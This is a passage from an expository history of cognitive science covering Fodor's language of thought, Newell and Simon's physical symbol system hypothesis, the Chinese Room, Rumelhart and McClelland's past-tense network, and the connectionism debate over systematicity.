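3. It looks for a stored sentence that matches this string mark for mark, and finds one.
4. It copies whatever comes after THEN into the belief box.

The box now contains THE MATCH IS OFF. The mechanism would work the same way on meaningless marks, producing % from # and IF # THEN %.

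The new belief must be true if the old ones were, because a sentence of the form IF P THEN Q is false whenever P is true and Q is false. So if both stored sentences are true, the match must be off. The mechanism's steps depend only on the symbols' shapes, but logicians chose the rule so that the steps preserve truth. Fodor thought this answered an old question about how a merely physical thing could be rational.

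A mechanism can just as easily follow a bad rule. It could look for a sentence identical to the part after THEN and copy the part before it. Given IF IT IS RAINING THEN THE MATCH IS OFF and THE MATCH IS OFF, it would conclude IT IS RAINING, even though the match might be off because the visiting team missed its train. The theory therefore explains how a machine could reason well, but not how people came to have good rules.

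Some philosophers object that Fodor's account gives meaning no role in causing what we think and do. If I intend to walk to the grocery store, it seems to matter that my intention is about the grocery store and not the post office. If only the shapes of the symbols have effects, it's hard to see how their meaning could matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, many regard Fodor's attempts to solve this problem as unsatisfactory. Other philosophers hold that some computations respond to meaning. They can still explain the inference about the match, because they too can say that one operation applies to every sentence with the right structure.

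The operations also do not explain what gives symbols their meaning. Fodor had a separate theory of meaning, in which the symbol HORSE means horse because horses cause it. A cow seen on a dark evening may also cause it, but only because horses do.

### The only game in town

Fodor's main argument in 1975 was that psychology already depended on a language of thought. The theories of perception, decision-making and speech comprehension that he found credible all treated these processes as computations. When people decide whether to take an umbrella, for instance, they compare outcomes that haven't happened, so they need some way to represent them. Computation requires a medium for such representations. Fodor wrote that no other kind of theory was even "remotely plausible", and that a remotely plausible theory is better than none. He concluded that psychologists were "provisionally committed"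 to a language of thought. Philosophers call this the "only game in town" argument.

An argument of this kind depends on the lack of a good alternative. In the 1980s connectionist networks offered a way of modelling thought without sentence-like symbols, so Fodor and Pylyshyn had to argue that these networks could not explain thought.

The argument also moves too quickly from a medium of representation to a language, because the medium could work more like a map. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way using mental maps, and there is now broad agreement that mammals navigate with representations of spatial layout. In a 1978 experiment, Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had people memorise a map and then imagine a black dot moving from one place on it to another. The farther apart the places were, the longer people took to respond, as if they were scanning a picture.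 Pylyshyn suggested that people's tacit knowledge could produce the same result without any inner picture.

Maps can be productive and systematic too. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson pointed out that map-makers who can show Boston north of New York can also show New York north of Boston, and that they can draw an unlimited number of arrangements of cities. So these properties are evidence that thoughts have structure, but not that they are structured like sentences.

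Maps and pictures are bad at expressing logical relations. No ordinary map shows that if the ferry isn't running, then either the bridge is open or the island is cut off. Fodor also argued that a picture alone is neither true nor false, because nothing in it settles which claim it makes. A picture of John with a large stomach could be used to claim that he is fat, that he is standing up, or that he is wearing shoes. In 1975 Fodor allowed that images might exist in the mind alongside inner sentences, and many cognitive scientists now accept that the mind uses a mixture of formats.

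The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), added that computational models of the mind rarely use representations much like sentences. They use arrays of visible surfaces, for example, or networks of linked concepts. The success of these models is much better evidence for mental representation in general than for a mental language.

### What Fodor thought computation could not explain

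Fodor never believed that his theory covered the whole mind. He expressed doubts in the last chapter of *The Language of Thought*, and in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he divided the mind into two kinds of system. *Modules* are specialised systems, such as those for early vision, that work mostly with their own information. For example, two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards, and they still look unequal after we measure them, because what we know doesn't reach the part of the mind that judges length. *Central systems* combine information from all the senses to form beliefs and make plans. Fodor thought the computational theory was most likely to be true of modules.

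In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor tried to explain why. He was responding to books by Pinker and Henry Plotkin that applied computation, together with evolution, to much more of the mind. His main example was *abduction*, or inference to the best explanation. A woman comes home to a dark house and wonders whether a bulb has gone, the power is out or her friends are hiding behind the sofa. The best explanation depends on whether the streetlights are on, whether it's her birthday, and potentially on anything else she believes. Fodor called properties such as an explanation's simplicity, or how well it fits with her other beliefs, *global* because they depend on the whole set of beliefs.

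He illustrated the problem with the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. This disrupts a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. How much a thought complicates a plan affects what people go on to think.
2. Classical computation responds only to a thought's *syntax*, meaning which symbols it contains and how they are arranged.
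3. The syntax of NO WIND TOMORROW is the same whichever plan it joins.
4. If its effect depended only on its syntax, it would therefore complicate every plan by the same amount.
5. It doesn't, so classical computation can't be the whole story about thinking.

Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, rejected step 4. The same thing can make the same contribution everywhere and still have different effects, because the effect also depends on what is already there. Adding a gram of matter to the Moon makes almost no difference to its size, but adding it to a star on the verge of collapse might make an enormous one. They also gave a geometrical example, in which a shape is simpler if it has fewer sides. Three small squares in an L make a six-sided figure, and adding a fourth in the corner makes the figure simpler by turning it into a large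 square with four sides. Adding the same small square to a different figure can make that figure more complex.

The inference about the match works the same way. IT IS RAINING leads to a new belief only if the right IF sentence is in the box, though its symbols are the same in both cases.

Ludwig and Schneider also found a contradiction in how Fodor set up the argument. He defined the simplicity of a belief as whatever determines how much it complicates any theory one adds it to. A property defined that way can't change from one theory to another, but his argument needed simplicity to depend on context.

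Pinker replied that Fodor was attacking a view nobody holds, that the mind is built like a Turing machine. This is only partly fair, because the argument about the wind applies to any system that responds only to form, with or without a tape. Pinker's stronger point is that Fodor based his model of abduction on what science achieved over many centuries, and individual common sense is much less impressive. The gap between what people do and what computational models can do may therefore be smaller than Fodor thought.

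Fodor had considered letting a computation take in all of a person's beliefs at once, so that global properties would show up in the form of the whole set. He objected that this would require processing an implausible amount of information for every decision. Ludwig and Schneider treated finding the relevant beliefs as a separate problem, which their reply does not solve. Someone planning to sail to Chicago, for example, thinks of the wind almost immediately, without first going through everything else she knows.

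## 1976: Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis

Fodor's theory in *The Language of Thought* (1975) was about human thought. Newell and Simon made a more general claim that October in their lecture accepting the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. The lecture was published the following March. They proposed that anything with general intelligence, whether a person, a computer or an unknown creature, must be a particular kind of machine, which they called a *physical symbol system*.

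Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and to plate tectonics. Each is a short, general statement about what scientists should look for, and researchers fill in the details later. The comparison with germ theory is a little generous. As they pointed out, germ theory is important even though many diseases aren't caused by germs. But a single generally intelligent system that wasn't a symbol system would refute their hypothesis.

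### The definition

In a physical symbol system, *symbols* are physical patterns that can be parts of larger structures called *expressions*, in which they stand in some physical relation, such as being next to each other. At any moment the system holds a collection of expressions and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. In the table of memory cells for "(P or Q) and R", the entries "P" and "or" are symbols and the linked cells form an expression.

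Newell and Simon added two notions that connect expressions to what they stand for:

- *Designation*. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. In the same table, the entry *go to 20* designates the list that starts at cell 20.
- *Interpretation*. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out. A program might store the instruction "swap the two sides" as a list, which the machine reads and obeys. Since instructions are expressions too, the system can also write new ones.

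The system must also meet five requirements:

1. A symbol can designate any expression whatsoever. Nothing about the mark "P" limits what it can stand for. This freedom belongs only to simple symbols, since the parts of a complex expression and their arrangement determine what it designates.
2. For every process the machine is capable of, some expression designates it.
3. The machine has processes for creating any expression, and for modifying any expression in any way.
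4. Expressions are stable. They last until something changes or deletes them.
5. The number of expressions the system can hold is essentially unbounded.

A machine can compute without meeting all these requirements. The digit-flipping machine can't carry out instructions written on its tape, so it isn't a physical symbol system. General-purpose computers closely resemble physical symbol systems, and Newell and Simon thought the closest resemblance was in a machine defined by LISP, the list-processing language that John McCarthy created in 1959 and 1960.

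### The hypothesis

Newell and Simon stated their hypothesis in one sentence: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that any system that shows general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that any physical symbol system of sufficient size can be organised to show general intelligence. An unintelligent payroll computer is not a counterexample, because the claim is only that someone could program a big enough computer to be intelligent. They used "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope as a human being's. In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its own ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. This definition describes behaviour and doesn't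 mention understanding or experience.

Every physical symbol system is a universal machine, but the hypothesis claims more than that a computer with the right program could do whatever the brain does. The old argument for that weaker claim is that the brain is a physical thing and a universal computer can compute whatever any machine can. But suppose the program simulated a brain neuron by neuron. Its symbols would stand for voltages and connections, not for anything the simulated person was thinking about, so the simulation would not show that the brain itself manipulates symbols.

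Newell and Simon insisted that they were making a stronger claim, about *architecture*, the basic organisation of an intelligent system. If they were right, a person planning a trip has stored expressions that designate trains and cities, and processes that copy, alter and carry out those expressions. That could be false even if a computer could simulate every brain perfectly. Most of what they added is the claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence. The claim that they are sufficient goes beyond the old argument only if the symbols stand for what the system is thinking about, such as knights and bishops, and not for its neurons.

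The hypothesis also commits Newell and Simon to the claim that the human mind is a universal machine, which most computationalists avoid. A patient person with pencil and paper can follow any rulebook, as Turing's clerk does, and this gives the claim some support. But that person relies heavily on the written page for memory.

### The evidence in 1976

Newell and Simon knew of no way to prove the hypothesis by logic, so they appealed to three kinds of evidence.

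Newell and Simon's evidence for sufficiency was working programs. Researchers would choose a task that calls for intelligence and write a program to do it, much as early supporters of germ theory would choose a disease and look for the germ. Scores of programs, perhaps hundreds, followed the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver. Within ten or fifteen years, chess programs went from playing legally, to playing like beginners, to competing with serious amateurs. Newell and Simon acknowledged that few programs worked at an expert's level. The best-known exceptions were Arthur Samuel's draughts player and DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory data. They also acknowledged that programs for seeing, understanding speech and moving robots through real rooms were nowhere near human performance.

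These results were good evidence that symbol manipulation is enough for a range of narrow, well-defined skills, but weak evidence about general intelligence, because many programs that each do one thing are not the same as one program that can cope with any situation. The programmers had also done part of the thinking, since they usually decided what counted as a possible state and a possible move.

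Newell and Simon's evidence that intelligence requires a symbol system came from models of human behaviour. If people are intelligent because they are symbol systems, then symbol-manipulating programs should be able to reproduce how people think. By 1976 such models dominated the study of problem solving, concept learning, and long-term memory. Their success supports the use of symbols in slow, deliberate thought. But as with the letter puzzles, a program that matches someone's steps shows only that a symbol system could produce them, and doesn't rule out other kinds of system. Humans are also only one kind of intelligent system, so evidence from them gives limited support to a law about all intelligent systems.

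Newell and Simon's last kind of evidence was the lack of specific rivals. Neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology, a school that explained perception and thought by the way the mind organises wholes, had shown that its mechanisms were enough to produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. Both were also so vague that a programmer could reinterpret them as symbol processing. This was a fair criticism of the two schools, but the lack of rivals was the weakest of the three kinds of evidence because, like Fodor's "only game in town" argument, it would last only until someone built a rival. Newell and Simon also passed over trainable neural networks, such as the perceptron that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. Those networks could do little in 1976, but they were precisely specified.

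### Heuristic search

A system could manipulate symbols in many ways, so Newell and Simon added a second hypothesis about how symbol systems solve problems. According to the *heuristic search hypothesis*, a system represents possible solutions as expressions, and generates and modifies these expressions until it produces one that solves the problem.

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Newell and Simon replied that a system can have a *test* for solutions without having a way to produce one directly. Chess players can recognise checkmate, for example, but nobody has a procedure that always leads to it. The system instead uses a *generator*, a process that produces candidates for the test.

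A bad generator produces too many possibilities to search. If every chess position offered 30 moves, looking four moves ahead would mean considering 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or 810,000, lines of play. A good generator uses information about the problem to narrow the search. To solve 7*x* + 2 = 4*x* + 11, it's much better to notice that the solution must have the form "*x* = something" and remove whatever doesn't fit than to try numbers at random. Subtracting 4*x* from both sides gives 3*x* + 2 = 11, subtracting 2 gives 3*x* = 9, and dividing by 3 gives *x* = 3, without the search ever branching.

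The amount of searching is a poor measure of intelligence. Chess programs sometimes examined a million or more branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred, apparently because they could recognise something like 50,000 patterns and knew how to respond to each. Newell and Simon concluded that brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess. This proved wrong for machines in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, which examined more than a hundred million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Their account still describes human players well, so chess is a clear case of two systems reaching similar results by very different processes.

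### Designation and belief

Newell and Simon's theory and Fodor's are both versions of classical computationalism. They were developed in response to different problems, but they are so similar that writers sometimes treat them as one. For example, *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) reconstructs a single definition of a symbol system from Newell, Pylyshyn, Fodor and the founders of computing theory.

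Newell and Simon had to explain how a symbol in a machine can be *about* something. They modeled this on the memory address, so a symbol designates whatever it gives the system access to. Fodor wanted to explain belief and desire, so he needed inner sentences that can be true or false. Access explains belief poorly, because someone can think about Napoleon, whom they can't affect, or about a unicorn, which doesn't exist.

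Mistakes are also a problem. In *Situated Action* (1993), Vera and Simon considered a system in which certain patterns of light create the symbol CAT. They noted that the symbol doesn't guarantee that there is a cat, since the system's perception may be inaccurate. But if foxes at dusk also create the symbol, something has to make it a wrong symbol for a fox and not a correct symbol for "cat or fox". The idea of access doesn't settle this. Fodor tried to answer this question with his theory of meaning, in which a cow can trigger HORSE only because horses do. Vera and Simon left the full theory to philosophers and referred readers to Putnam and Saul Kripke.

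Newell and Simon also required an expression for every process a system can carry out, whereas Fodor allowed a mind to follow a rule that it doesn't represent. They meant their hypothesis to cover all of intelligence, but Fodor doubted that computation could account for how people reach the best explanation of what they see.

### Strict and loose symbols

By the late 1980s some researchers, in a movement called *situated action*, were arguing that much intelligent behaviour needs no internal model of the world. The movement's supporters often cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built robots that wandered around offices without a central map. The lowest layer of control treated each sonar reading as a force pushing the robot away from the detected object, added up the forces, and turned the robot in the resulting direction. Brooks presented the robots as examples of intelligence without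 representation.

Vera and Simon replied that Brooks's robots were "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". In their account, the sensors turned information into symbols, and the robot processed these to produce motor symbols, which caused movement. They used the term "symbol" so broadly that an activated neuron could be one, and DNA certainly contained them. In a footnote, they also counted as a symbol system a neural network that helped steer Navlab, an experimental self-driving vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

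Dean Pomerleau, who had built the network, ALVINN, objected. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, accused Vera and Simon of stretching the hypothesis too far by trying to squeeze ALVINN into an "already bulging symbolist tent". They wanted to keep *symbols* separate from *signals*, such as the changing level of activity in a unit. Touretzky (1993), in *The Hearts of Symbols*, had already defined symbols strictly, as things that combine to produce systematic, structured representations. He argued that a network Terry Regier had trained to recognise spatial relations such as "above" in simple cartoons had no symbols. It only output a 1 when the relation was present, and couldn't combine "above" with anything else.

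On the loose reading, the hypothesis says very little. Almost anything that senses its surroundings and responds to them contains patterns that make a difference to what it does. Even a thermostat comes close to qualifying. No discovery about the brain could then show that the brain isn't a symbol system, so the claim of necessity is safe but empty. The claim of sufficiency loses its interest too. According to Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system*, Touretzky and Pomerleau remarked that if symbols and signals are the same thing, only "a dualist or some other sort of mystic" would deny it, because symbol systems can compute anything that any computer can. (A dualist holds that the mind is not physical.)

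The 1975 lecture fits the strict reading better. The original definition requires expressions that last until something deletes them, but Brooks's robots did not keep information after using it, and they could not create arbitrary expressions. Vera and Simon's own summary is stricter than their examples, because it requires an intelligent system to be able to build, store and modify complex structures of patterns. Clancey (1993), in a reply also called *Situated Action*, accepted that people can usefully call both smoke signals and neural maps symbols, but argued that a science of symbols has to distinguish between such different forms of representation.

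On the strict reading, the hypothesis is falsifiable, as an empirical hypothesis should be. It implies that a neural network without combinable symbols could never be generally intelligent, so building a generally intelligent one would refute it.

### The Chinese Room

In a 1980 paper, *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle argued against the idea that running a program could be enough to have a mind. He was thinking of programs that answer questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying, such a program can answer that he didn't eat it, though the story doesn't say so.

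Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and instructions in English. The instructions tell him how to match Chinese characters with one another by shape alone, and which ones to send out. One batch is a story, another is a list of questions about it, and the characters he sends out are the answers, though he doesn't know this. He becomes so good at it that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the story. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running the program can't be enough for understanding.

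*Intentionality and Computationalism* treats the physical symbol system hypothesis as the same assumption as what Searle called "strong AI", the target of his argument, but the two differ slightly. Newell and Simon defined general intelligent action by behaviour, and Searle granted that his Chinese room could behave perfectly. His argument therefore does not contradict their hypothesis as worded, but attacks the stronger claim that a symbol system could *understand* as people do. He had grounds for attributing that claim to them, citing a 1963 paper in which they had said that the cognition they claimed for computers was the same as that of human beings.

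Many critics answered that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded to this *systems reply* by having the man memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't know which character means "hamburger". Defenders of the reply say this shows only that the man doesn't understand, and that the program running in his head might support a second mind that does. Searle thought this assumed what it was meant to prove. His own argument depends on an intuition about a man who has memorised a rulebook far too long for anyone to learn, and such intuitions are probably not very reliable.

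In the *robot reply*, critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have causal links to the things they stand for. This fits Newell and Simon's notion of designation, which requires that a system can affect objects or respond to them. Searle answered that if he sat inside the robot, the camera would only send him more characters, and he wouldn't know they came from a camera. Harnad held that with the right sensors the whole system would understand, even though the man inside would not. Touretzky thought this question mattered more to philosophers than to scientists, but he expected a room without senses to be a strange thinker. For example, if a correspondent asked it to go to the window and describe the view, any answer would be a fraud.

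The argument applies whatever sort of program the instructions contain. They could tell the man to multiply numbers by weights, add the results and pass them on, as a neural network does, and he would understand no more Chinese than before. In 1980 Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes that copied the neurons of a Chinese speaker, and he argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand. So if the Chinese Room refutes the classical theory's account of understanding, it refutes the same claim about a neural network run as a program. Harnad disagreed in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, arguing that nonsymbolic models are immune to the argument. That is plausible for a part such as an eye or a camera, which has to respond to light and can't be replaced by a man following rules. It is much less plausible for a network simulated on a digital computer,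 because the man could do every step by hand.

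## 1986 to 1988: neural networks as a rival, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In 1976 Newell and Simon could argue that nobody had a specific alternative to symbol systems as a theory of intelligence. By 1986 connectionism was such an alternative. That year the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, with a team called the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) Research Group, published two volumes of theory and working models, and connectionism soon had a large following.

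The group's name describes its proposal. Processing is *parallel* because many simple units excite and inhibit one another at the same time. It is *distributed* because a pattern of activity over many units represents a thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The system's knowledge is stored in the weights of its connections, not in statements that a processor looks up. Rumelhart and McClelland thought such networks could be a basis for modelling cognition in general, and wanted to replace the "computer metaphor" with a "brain metaphor".

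Several facts about people seemed to support the neural network view. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, but people recognise a word or a picture in well under a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row. Brain damage usually weakens memory by degrees and seldom erases one particular fact. People also know many things they can't put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle or what a friend looks like.

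### Comed, camed and came

The group's best-known model learned the past tense of English verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland chose this subject for *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* because linguists often cited it as proof that children learn rules.

Children learn the past tense in roughly three stages. At first they use only a few past tenses, mostly of common irregular verbs, and correctly say *came*, *got* and *went*. Later they use many more, most of them regular, such as *wiped* and *pulled*, but they start making mistakes on verbs they used to get right, saying *comed* or even *camed*. At this stage they can also form the past tense of invented verbs. In 1958 Jean Berko found that children who had accepted *rick* as a word for some action tended to say that somebody *ricked*. In the last stage the correct irregular forms return, while new verbs still get *-ed*. The recovery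 takes several years, during which the same child may say *came*, *comed* and *camed* in one conversation.

The usual explanation was that children begin by memorising words, then discover the rule "add *-ed*", apply it too widely, and finally learn the exceptions. On this view the rule is stored in the child's head, though the child can't put it into words. Rumelhart and McClelland suggested that behaviour can fit a rule that isn't stored anywhere in the mechanism producing it. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern can be described by a rule but comes from balls of wax pressing against one another.

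### How the network codes a verb

The network's 460 input units represent the sound of a verb's basic form, and its 460 output units represent the sound of the past tense. Every input unit connects to every output unit, which makes 211,600 connections, and there are no hidden units.

A word is a sequence of sounds, but a unit can only be on or off. To represent the order of the sounds, Rumelhart and McClelland borrowed a scheme from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, who had proposed cutting words into overlapping groups of three sounds. With # for the edge of a word, *cat* becomes #ka, kat and at#. These pieces don't have to be listed in order, because they fit together in only one way.

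Rumelhart and McClelland counted about 35 sounds in English, which gives 35 × 35 × 35, or 42,875, possible triples, even without those at the edges of words. A unit for each triple would have required about two billion connections. Such units would also be too specific, since nothing learned about *kat* would carry over to *kap*. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore made each unit stand for a triple of *features* of sounds. One unit, for instance, stands for a consonant that interrupts the flow of air through the mouth, then a vowel, then another such consonant. It comes on for *came*, *tip* and *bid*. Each triple of sounds turns on sixteen feature units, plus a fixed selection of similar ones that helps the network generalise.

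An output unit adds up the weights on its connections from the active input units. The further the total is above the unit's threshold, the more likely the unit is to come on. The weights start at zero. After each attempt, the learning procedure compares every output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit was off and should have been on, the procedure adds 1 to the weights from the active input units and lowers the unit's threshold by 1. If the unit was on and should have been off, it does the opposite. This is essentially the procedure Frank Rosenblatt used for his perceptrons.

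### Why the network forgets and relearns

Rumelhart and McClelland explained the three stages with a much smaller network of eight input and eight output units. Each input turns on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular "past tense" keeps the first two and swaps the last, so 2 4 7 becomes 2 4 8, and 1 6 8 becomes 1 6 7. One of the eighteen possible inputs, 1 4 7, is an exception and stays the same.

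They first trained the network on just two patterns, the exception and a regular one. After twenty rounds it set nearly 90% of its output units correctly. With so few examples there was no rule to find, and it learned the two as separate facts. Then they trained it on all eighteen. After ten rounds it had picked up the regularity and was giving 1 4 8 for the exception. After forty it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. After 500 it was almost always right on every pattern.

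A single set of weights can produce both the rule and the exception. Suppose that the weights into output unit 7 are −3 from input 7, 3 from input 8, 2 from each of inputs 1 and 4, and 0 from the rest, and that the unit comes on whenever its total is above zero. The regular input 2 4 7 gives 2 − 3 = −1, so unit 7 stays off, as the rule requires. The exception 1 4 7 gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so unit 7 comes on. The network is slow to find weights like these because seventeen of every eighteen lessons push it towards the rule, and each correction for 1 4 7 disturbs the output for similar inputs, such as 2 4 7 and 1 5 7.

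### Results on familiar and unfamiliar verbs

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the full network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 verbs 190 times. By the end the network made almost no errors on them.

The network went through the three stages on the irregular verbs it had learned first. It did well on them for the first ten rounds, favoured forms like *gived* over *gave* from about the eleventh round to the thirtieth, and then slowly returned to the correct forms. Like children, it tended to leave verbs that end in *t* or *d* unchanged, as if they were all like *hit*. Children add *-ed* wrongly most often to verbs like *blow* and least often to verbs like *catch*, and the order was roughly the same for the network.

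Rumelhart and McClelland then froze the weights and gave the network 86 less common verbs that it had not been trained on. It set more than 90% of the output features correctly. To turn the features into words, they added a procedure that searched for the strings of sounds that best fitted the output, and counted every string whose strength passed a threshold. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, only the correct past tense passed. For another 12, it passed along with another string. For 6, only wrong answers passed, and for the other 6, including *jump* and *warm*, nothing did.

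| Verb | Past tenses that passed the threshold |
|---|---|
| weep | weeped, wept |
| cling | clinged, clung |
| bid | bid |
| catch | catched |
| slip | slept |
| step | stepted |
| mail | mailed, membled |

The results for *weep* and *cling* are impressive because they show that the network had learned small patterns among the irregular verbs, such as *sleep* and *slept*, as well as the regular pattern. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that the rule only describes the language. On their account, children need not work out the rule or decide which verbs are regular, because one procedure produces every past tense, whether regular or irregular, familiar or new.

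### Pinker and Prince's criticisms

The longest reply was *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), by Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince. They argued that the network was wrong as an account of how children learn, though they called it a "tour de force" and praised it for making precise predictions that nobody could adjust afterwards to fit the facts.

Some of their criticisms are about how the network codes words. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *albal*, meaning "straight", and *albalbal*, meaning "ramrod straight". Both words break into the same set of triples, so the network could not distinguish them. *Slit* and *silt* have no triple in common, although they sound so alike that words of this kind have often changed into one another in the history of languages.

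Other criticisms apply to any network that goes directly from the sound of a verb to the sound of its past tense. *Ring* and *wring* sound the same, but their past tenses are *rang* and *wrung*. People keep the two verbs apart because they store them in memory as different words, but this network represents only sounds. The same *-ed* ending also appears outside the past tense, as in "it has opened", "it was being opened" and "a recently opened box". A linguist can write one rule for how *-ed* is pronounced differently after *walk*, *jog* and *sweat*, and apply it to all these uses, but the network learned the pattern only for the past tense.

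Pinker and Prince also rejected the explanation of the three stages. The network's performance dips when the trainers cut the share of irregular verbs in its input from 80% to 20% between one round and the next. Rumelhart and McClelland had conceded that this exaggerated the change in a child's experience, but pointed out that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point. Without evidence that the mixture of verbs changes in the same way just before children start saying *comed*, the match between the curves is weak support for the model.

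Finally, Pinker and Prince objected to the number of errors the network made on unfamiliar verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland had anticipated this, pointing out that the young children in Berko's study gave the regular past tense of her invented verbs only 51% of the time. But those children were in kindergarten and first grade and still learning, whereas the network had been through about 80,000 lessons and had learned its 420 verbs almost perfectly. Rumelhart and McClelland also admitted that people were unlikely to produce anything like *membled*.

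Some of these faults look fixable. A network with a better code for sounds could tell *albal* from *albalbal*, and one that received meanings as well as sounds could tell *ring* from *wring*. But Pinker and Prince thought many of the failures came from connectionism itself, and that connectionists could fix these only by copying the symbolic theory.

The argument went on for decades. A symbolic learning program did better than the existing networks on new verbs, and then an improved network did better than the program. McClelland and Patterson argued that the evidence about regular verbs favours networks, because children learn the regular pattern gradually, and a verb's sound and meaning affect how people use it. If people applied a uniform rule, they should acquire it suddenly, and neither sound nor meaning should matter. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, found it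 unclear who had won, but thought the network's main ideas had spread through the study of language, where researchers now paid much more attention to statistical patterns. Even Pinker and Prince accepted that the network was a valuable demonstration of what such models can do, and the dispute was about whether people do it that way.

### Two machines that infer A from "A and B"

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that Pinker and Prince had by far the stronger case in the argument over verbs. Their own objection, also published in 1988, was that no connectionist network, however well trained, could explain some very general facts about thought.

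Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that connectionists, like classical theorists, believed that the mind represents the world. The dispute was over how representations relate to one another. They defined a classical theory by two conditions. The first is *constituent structure*, meaning that complex representations are built from meaningful parts. The second is *structure-sensitive operations*, which apply to representations because of their form. A system that stores structured expressions but ignores their structure when processing them fails the second condition, so it is not classical.

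Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the difference with two very simple machines, both of which can infer A from "A and B".

The connectionist machine is a network of nodes, each of which is one unit or a group of units. When the node labeled "A and B" becomes active, it activates the node labeled "A" through the connection between them.

Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the classical machine's tape, the machine writes P. For example, if "A and B" appears, it writes "A".

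Both machines draw the right conclusion. But on the tape, the expression "A and B" physically contains the expression "A", and the machine gets its conclusion by copying that part. In the network, the "A and B" node is connected to the "A" node but does not contain it, because the node has no parts, even though its label does.

The labels are also just notes for the human reader, so swapping them all would not change how activation spreads through the network. Changing the symbols on the classical machine's tape, however, does change what the machine does next.

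### Distributed patterns are not parts

A connectionist might answer that the nodes in a real network are not simple. In the PDP models, patterns over many units stand for things, and patterns have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that these are the wrong sort of parts, because the units that together stand for John might each stand for nothing, just as the individual letters of "John" stand for nothing.

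In some networks the units do stand for something, so a pattern for CUP might include a unit for *has a handle*. But "has a handle" is a fact about cups, not a part of the symbol CUP, just as "unmarried" is not part of the word "bachelor". The pattern still lacks the kind of structure that "John loves Mary" has, where "Mary" is part of the sentence.

Fodor and Pylyshyn then considered how such features could represent a whole thought. One suggestion was to represent the thought that John loves Mary as a set of active features:

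- *John is the one acting*
- *loving*
- *Mary is the one acted on*

The method fails when someone has two thoughts at once. If John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active features are John and Bill as subjects, loving and hating, and Mary and Sally as objects. The same six features would be active if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary, so the set doesn't show who loves or hates whom.

More specific features, such as one for *John is the one who loves Mary*, would solve this, but then the network would need a different feature for almost every thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn cited the psychologist George Miller's estimate that the number of grammatical twenty-word English sentences is of the same order as the number of seconds in the history of the universe. The remaining solution is to build complex features out of simpler ones with a grammar, which is the classical theory.

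### Memory and unlimited thoughts

Against connectionism, Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the argument from productivity a new form, which concerns memory.

People can understand longer sentences if they have more time, more motivation, or a pencil and paper. The natural explanation is that these add to their resources without changing their knowledge of the language. A Turing machine also separates the two, since more tape lets it handle longer problems without changing its table of rules. In a network, however, the connections serve as both memory and program, so adding units changes the connections and makes the network a different machine.

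Rumelhart and McClelland denied that unlimited capacity is essential to human thought. They pointed to sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but nearly impossible to follow. They asked why three clauses would be too many if people had a mechanism for putting clauses inside clauses without limit. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that other kinds of nesting are easy. Children easily follow a nursery rhyme about a dog that chased a cat that ate a rat, and so on. The hard sentences show only that some nested structures overload memory, and the easy ones show that people can handle nesting, which Rumelhart and McClelland needed to deny.

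Connectionists could still refuse to assume an unlimited capacity, so Fodor and Pylyshyn relied most on the argument from systematicity, which doesn't need that assumption.

### Minds without gaps

To explain systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined someone who learns a language from an enormous phrase book. Such a person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is learned separately. Native speakers who can say one can also say the other. People do learn vocabulary entry by entry, and can know the word *cat* but not *conifer*, so systematicity must come from grammar.

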